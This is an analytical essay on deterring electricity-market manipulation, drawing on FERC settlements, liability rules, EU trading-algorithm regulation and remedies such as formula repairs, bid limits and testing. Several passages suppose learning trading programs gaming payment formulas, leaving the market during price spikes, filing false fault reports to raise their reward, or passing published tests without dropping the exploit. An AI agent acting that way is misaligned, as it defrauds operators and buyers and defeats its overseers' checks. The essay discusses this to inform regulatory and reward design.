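Suppose a scheme earns a gain *G*, and the regulator catches it with probability *p*. A seller whom the regulator catches returns *G* and pays a fine *F*. The expected profit is

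(1 − p) × G − p × F,

so the scheme pays when

p < G ÷ (G + F).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance. The lower it is, the stronger the deterrent, because even a small risk of detection then makes the scheme unprofitable. The settlements give these results:

| Settlement | Repaid | Penalty | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextEra | $381,724 | $105,000 | 78% |
| Crimson | $2,473,265 | $1,000,000 | 71% |
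| Vista | $1,670,000 | $1,000,000 | 63% |
| JP Morgan | $125 million | $285 million | 30% |
| Terra-Gen | $681,007 | $4,950,000 | 12% |

A trader who did what Vista did would profit, on average, unless the chance of being caught was at least 63 percent. For all 11 settlements that ended FERC investigations in fiscal 2025, across all markets, the combined threshold is 38 percent.

The formula also gives the fine needed for a given chance of detection. If regulators catch one scheme in four, the fine has to be at least three times the gain. For Vista, that would have been about $5 million, or five times what it paid. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be at least nine times the gain. Terra-Gen's penalty was about seven times its gain.

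These figures are only rough guides to deterrence. NextEra's violations came from outdated software, so nobody at the company was weighing the profit against the risk. The 78 percent figure applies to someone who copied the conduct on purpose and faced the same penalty. FERC would presumably fine that person more heavily, as it did Terra-Gen.

Being caught also brings costs beyond the penalty, such as lawyers' fees, compliance reports and damage to the company's reputation. If these had cost Vista another $1 million, its break-even chance would have been 46 percent. The calculation may differ for an individual trader, who can collect a bonus for the profit while the company pays the fine.

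The true gain is uncertain too. If a seller earned *G* but the regulator recovers only *R*, the scheme is profitable when p < G ÷ (R + F). Vista returned the payments it had received without deducting its costs. If those costs came to $200,000, its gain was $1.47 million and its break-even chance of detection was 55 percent. If investigators had found only half the gain, the formula would give 125 percent, meaning the scheme would have been profitable even if detection was certain.

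Delay also weakens a penalty. Terra-Gen paid its $4.95 million penalty about five years after the midpoint of the conduct. Discounted at 8 percent a year, the penalty was worth about $3.4 million at the time of the conduct, which raises the chance of being caught at which the conduct breaks even from 12 to about 17 percent. Delay mainly affects the penalty because the repayment included interest.

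Repeating a scheme makes it more likely to be caught. If a monitor had a 3 percent chance of noticing Vista's forecasts on any one day, it would have about a 63 percent chance of noticing them at least once in 33 days, which is just enough to make the scheme break even. A scheme that pays a large sum on a single day is harder to deter this way.

### What a regulator has to prove

Terra-Gen neither admitted nor denied manipulation, but it did admit breaking CAISO's rules. Those are different charges, and they require different proof about what people at the company knew:

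| Duty | State of mind FERC has to show | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-manipulation rule | Intent, knowledge or recklessness | Terra-Gen |
| CAISO's rule on expected conduct | The seller knew or should have known that it couldn't deliver | Vista |
| FERC's rule on accurate information | None, but a seller that took due care to prevent false statements has a defence | Crimson |
| CAISO's ban on departing from instructions while providing ancillary services | None | NextEra |

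The anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud. Recklessness is worse than ordinary carelessness and roughly means ignoring a risk so obvious that the person must have known about it.

If a learning program discovered Terra-Gen's tactic by itself and started disconnecting a battery whenever charging was expensive, FERC could show that the disconnections broke CAISO's rules without finding out why they happened. To prove fraud, it would have to show that a person intended the conduct, knew about it or recklessly ignored it.

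An owner's liability for fraud could change as the owner learns what the program is doing. If the program starts in July, its owner may know nothing until an engineer reads the logs in September. If the monitor asks about the disconnections in October and the owner lets the program continue, it is much easier to argue that the owner acted knowingly or recklessly. A fraud rule alone would therefore give the owner a reason not to read the logs. The other duties weaken that reason, because an owner can break them without knowing what the program is doing.

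Software can also leave good evidence of intent. If a test shows that the program leaves the market during price spikes, and a developer then removes the safeguard against this because it reduced profits, the record of that change could be as damaging as Terra-Gen's emails. A reward equal to the battery's settlement payments proves little, because it is an ordinary choice.

Truthful bids that exploit a bad formula are the hardest to penalize. FERC treats some of them as fraud because the trader's real purpose is to trigger a payment. A program that finds the same bids by chance has no such purpose, and if every number it submits is accurate, the rules on false information and delivery don't apply either. If no person understands the strategy, FERC may have little basis for a penalty, and the operator has to fix the formula.

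### Who answers for a learning program

The Crimson settlement gives some idea of how FERC might treat a battery run by several companies. One contractor helped develop the day-ahead bids, a second submitted them to CAISO, and a third was responsible for instructions about outages. FERC settled with the two owners, who paid both the penalty and the repayment, and none of the contractors was a party.

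It makes sense to hold the owner responsible first, because the owner receives the profit, has agreed to follow the operator's rules and can decide what the software may do. If owners could avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor or using a learning program, they would have a reason to hand over their riskiest decisions. Australia's energy regulator also holds owners responsible for automated bids.

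The case against holding only the owner responsible is strongest for small companies. The owner of a single battery may have no staff who can inspect a neural network, and may have bought the software for that reason. A large penalty for a strategy that nobody could reasonably have foreseen would punish the owner for bad luck and favour large companies that can afford their own testing teams.

Developers often know more than owners about the program and can correct a fault for many customers at once. If one company's software controls 40 batteries, fining each owner separately is a slow way to fix a shared fault. But a developer may not know about an owner's other plants or contracts, and the owner may have chosen the settings that made the exploit profitable.

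Traders' supervisors and company founders can be liable as well as the traders themselves. FERC's anti-manipulation rule applies to any entity, and City Power's founder had to pay a personal penalty. By the same reasoning, a developer who knowingly built a program to defraud a market operator could also be liable.

The fairest arrangement would probably separate repayment from punishment. The owner should return money for a service it didn't provide, even if nobody was at fault, because otherwise other participants would have to cover the loss. A penalty should depend on who knew about the conduct or failed to take reasonable care, though people could still dispute what counts as reasonable care with a learning program.

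### European rules for trading algorithms

In 2024 the European Union revised REMIT, its law on energy market abuse, through Regulation (EU) 2024/1106. The revision defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with limited or no human intervention. This definition covers fixed optimisation software as well as learning programs.

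Companies that trade by algorithm must notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. They must set suitable trading limits, test and monitor their systems, and have controls to prevent erroneous orders and breaches of the law. They must also keep records, and the regulator can ask for a description of their strategies and details of their tests.

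European law relies less on intent than FERC's rule. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone meant it to. A regulator could therefore act against a program that regularly offered power it couldn't deliver, even without first showing that its owner had planned this. Intent does matter for attempted manipulation.

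The new duties should make investigations easier, because a company can't as easily claim to have no records of how its software worked. They are less likely to stop a program from exploiting a badly designed payment with truthful orders. Such a program could stay within its trading limits, submit no erroneous orders and still be paid for providing nothing useful.

Regulators can describe the unwanted behaviour itself, as Ofgem did in 2026 for British batteries that resell the same energy. Such guidance gives developers a specific behaviour to test for. It can also establish what an owner should have known, but only for tactics the regulator has already discovered.

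### Repairing the formula

Correcting a payment formula works equally well against people and programs, and it doesn't require proof of intent. For example, PJM's single signal ended the mismatch between what PJM bought and what it paid for. A correction can also take effect within weeks, while many of the penalties described earlier took years.

Most repairs close only one route to exploitation at a time. In September 2022, CAISO ended make-whole payments for battery charging or discharging forced by a particular real-time constraint. The period covered by the Crimson settlement began less than two weeks later. The batteries in that settlement collected day-ahead payments for energy, which the repair didn't affect. There is no sign that their owners were responding to the repair, but a learning program retrained after it could have found this remaining route.

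CAISO made broader changes the next year. FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2023) accepted a rule that batteries must submit real-time energy bids to cover the ancillary services they have sold day-ahead. These bids let CAISO's software charge or discharge a battery so that it can provide the service. The order also accepted a clarification that CAISO would account for how providing regulation changes a battery's charge.

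Accounting for the energy a battery gains from the regulation signal matters most for long awards. Suppose a battery sells 40 megawatts of regulation down for four hours, and the signal typically adds 0.2 megawatt-hours per hour for each megawatt sold. The battery would gain 32 megawatt-hours. Software that ignores this gain could sell the fourth hour even though the battery will be nearly full by then.

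Fixing a market rule can hurt honest sellers, and Pacific Gas and Electric objected on these grounds in 2022. The 2023 changes helped honest sellers in one respect, by compensating batteries for missed sales when CAISO orders them to hold their charge.

### Limiting bids automatically

A bid limit reduces the profit from many exploits, including some that the operator hasn't discovered. If the battery in the Crimson example had been limited to bids of $150 or less, its make-whole payment would have fallen from $451,200 to $43,200. A similar limit also worked well against markups in the California simulation by Yu, Liu and Price.

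A bid limit has to be reasonably close to the plant's real cost. JP Morgan could ask for twice its estimated cost to run a plant at minimum output, so it made large profits without exceeding the limit. A bid limit also would not have stopped City Power, which profited from the volume of its trades, or Terra-Gen, which saved money by not delivering.

A tight limit can make honest sellers lose money if the operator underestimates their costs. Suppose the gas plant in FERC's closed inquiry had an estimated cost of $50 per megawatt-hour and a real cost of $95. A limit of 10 percent above the estimate would cut its offer to $55, and the plant could lose $40 on every megawatt-hour it sold.

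Costs are especially hard to estimate for batteries, because their main cost is often the later sale they give up by selling now. A battery that can sell for $150 at seven in the evening shouldn't have to sell for $60 at three in the afternoon just because charging cost it $40. The 2023 order also allowed CAISO to include such missed sales in its day-ahead cost estimates. This protects honest owners but adds another possible source of error to the estimates.

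### Making sellers pay for non-delivery

Taking back the payment for a service that was not delivered is a weak deterrent without an additional fine. A seller that never delivers keeps the money whenever the operator misses the failure and only has to return it when caught, so non-delivery is profitable unless the operator detects every failure.

It is weaker still when failing to deliver avoids a cost, as it did for Terra-Gen. The charge then has to rise with the real-time price, and in the earlier example it reaches $6,300 when the price is $400.

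The owner of a battery that has a genuine fault at the wrong moment would pay the same $6,300. If this happens in one hour out of 200, the average cost is $31.50 an hour. An owner selling 50 megawatts would need another 63 cents per megawatt to cover it, so buyers would pay more for regulation.

CAISO could exempt genuine faults, but it would then have to verify them. FERC's staff found that Terra-Gen had claimed some outages without a legitimate reason. A learning program that can submit fault reports could also learn to file false ones if doing so increased its reward. An exemption is safer if the operator requires evidence from the equipment and prevents the program from filing claims.

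Operators can't penalize a failure that nobody detects, and a shortfall like Hornsdale's can stay hidden until an emergency. Operators that pay for readiness therefore have to test for it occasionally, although the tests use some energy and cause some wear to honest sellers' equipment.

### Testing programs before use

Testing is the only one of the four remedies that can catch a faulty program before it enters the market. A developer could put the program in a simulator, offer it a profitable way to break the rules and see what it does. To test for Terra-Gen's tactic, the developer would simulate a price spike while the program holds a regulation-down award and count how often it leaves automatic control. A test for Hornsdale's failure would include a sudden loss of supply.

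The evidence for testing comes from simulations and is mixed. In the voltage study by Wolgast and colleagues, one algorithm found the exploit and another missed it, so a developer who used only the second might have concluded that the market was sound. None of the enforcement cases described here shows whether such tests would reduce exploitation in a live market.

A successful test also goes out of date. NextEra's controllers would have passed in November 2021 and failed in January 2022, because CAISO changed the rule in between. A program that keeps learning can also change under the same rules. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after every rule change and every significant round of training.

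Testing costs more per megawatt for small batteries than for large ones. If a full set of tests costs $50,000, that is $500 per megawatt for a 100-megawatt battery and $10,000 per megawatt for a 5-megawatt one. Operators could reduce this cost by publishing a common simulator and a set of known exploits. They would have to keep some tests private, because developers might otherwise train their programs to pass the published ones without removing the underlying behaviour.

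The remedies complement one another, as one can see by asking how each would have affected past conduct if a learning program had been responsible:

| Conduct | Formula repair | Bid limit | Charge for non-delivery | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson's make-whole payments | Removes the gain | Reduces it | Could offset some of it | Could find it if the simulator includes these payments |
| City Power's round trips | Removes the gain | No effect | No effect | Could find them |
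| Terra-Gen's departures | Needs a change to the non-delivery charge | No effect | Removes the gain if it rises with the price | Could find them if the program is able to leave |
| NextEra's outdated control rule | No effect | No effect | Reduces the gain | Works only if repeated after the rule change |

Operators should usually fix the payment formula first, because that removes the reward for exploiting it and doesn't depend on catching anyone. A bid limit is the most useful backup against unknown exploits, since it restricts how much an agent can earn from them. Charges and tests work better for services that a seller can promise but fail to deliver.

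### Putting the penalty into the reward

A fine deters a learning program only if its developers add the expected cost to the reward or restrict what the program can do.

Adding the expected cost may not be enough to keep the program in the market. In the earlier example based on Terra-Gen, leaving the market at a price of $400 saved the battery $5,600. Suppose the developer assumes a 10 percent chance of having to repay that amount and pay a penalty in the same proportion as Terra-Gen's. The expected cost is then about $4,630, which is less than the saving, so the program will still leave. At a 15 percent chance, the expected cost rises to about $6,950 and the program will stay.

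The program's compliance would then depend on a guess about how often FERC catches people. A direct restriction is more reliable. The owner can prevent the program from disconnecting the battery, reporting an outage or setting the midnight forecast. An honest owner loses very little from these restrictions, because the program can trade well without those powers.

Restrictions work less well when the exploit consists of ordinary bids, because the program exists to choose bids. Leaving make-whole payments out of the reward would remove the incentive to exploit them. But a plant that legitimately needs a $4,000 payment to cover its costs would then appear to lose $4,000 whenever it ran, so the program would learn to keep it switched off.

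A better reward would count make-whole payments only up to the plant's verified losses:

reward = market revenue + min(make-whole payment, verified loss) − verified costs,

where the verified loss is the amount by which costs exceed market revenue, or zero if they don't. On 22 September 2010, one of JP Morgan's units had a loss of $34,605 at market prices and received a make-whole payment of $159,987. This formula would have counted only $34,605 of the payment and given the program a reward of zero, so it would have had nothing to gain from a larger one.

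But the bank would have given up a profit of $125,382 for the day. An owner will choose such a reward only if it wants to comply or expects exploitation to cost more than it earns. Fines can therefore discourage exploitation indirectly, by changing what an owner trains its learning program to do.
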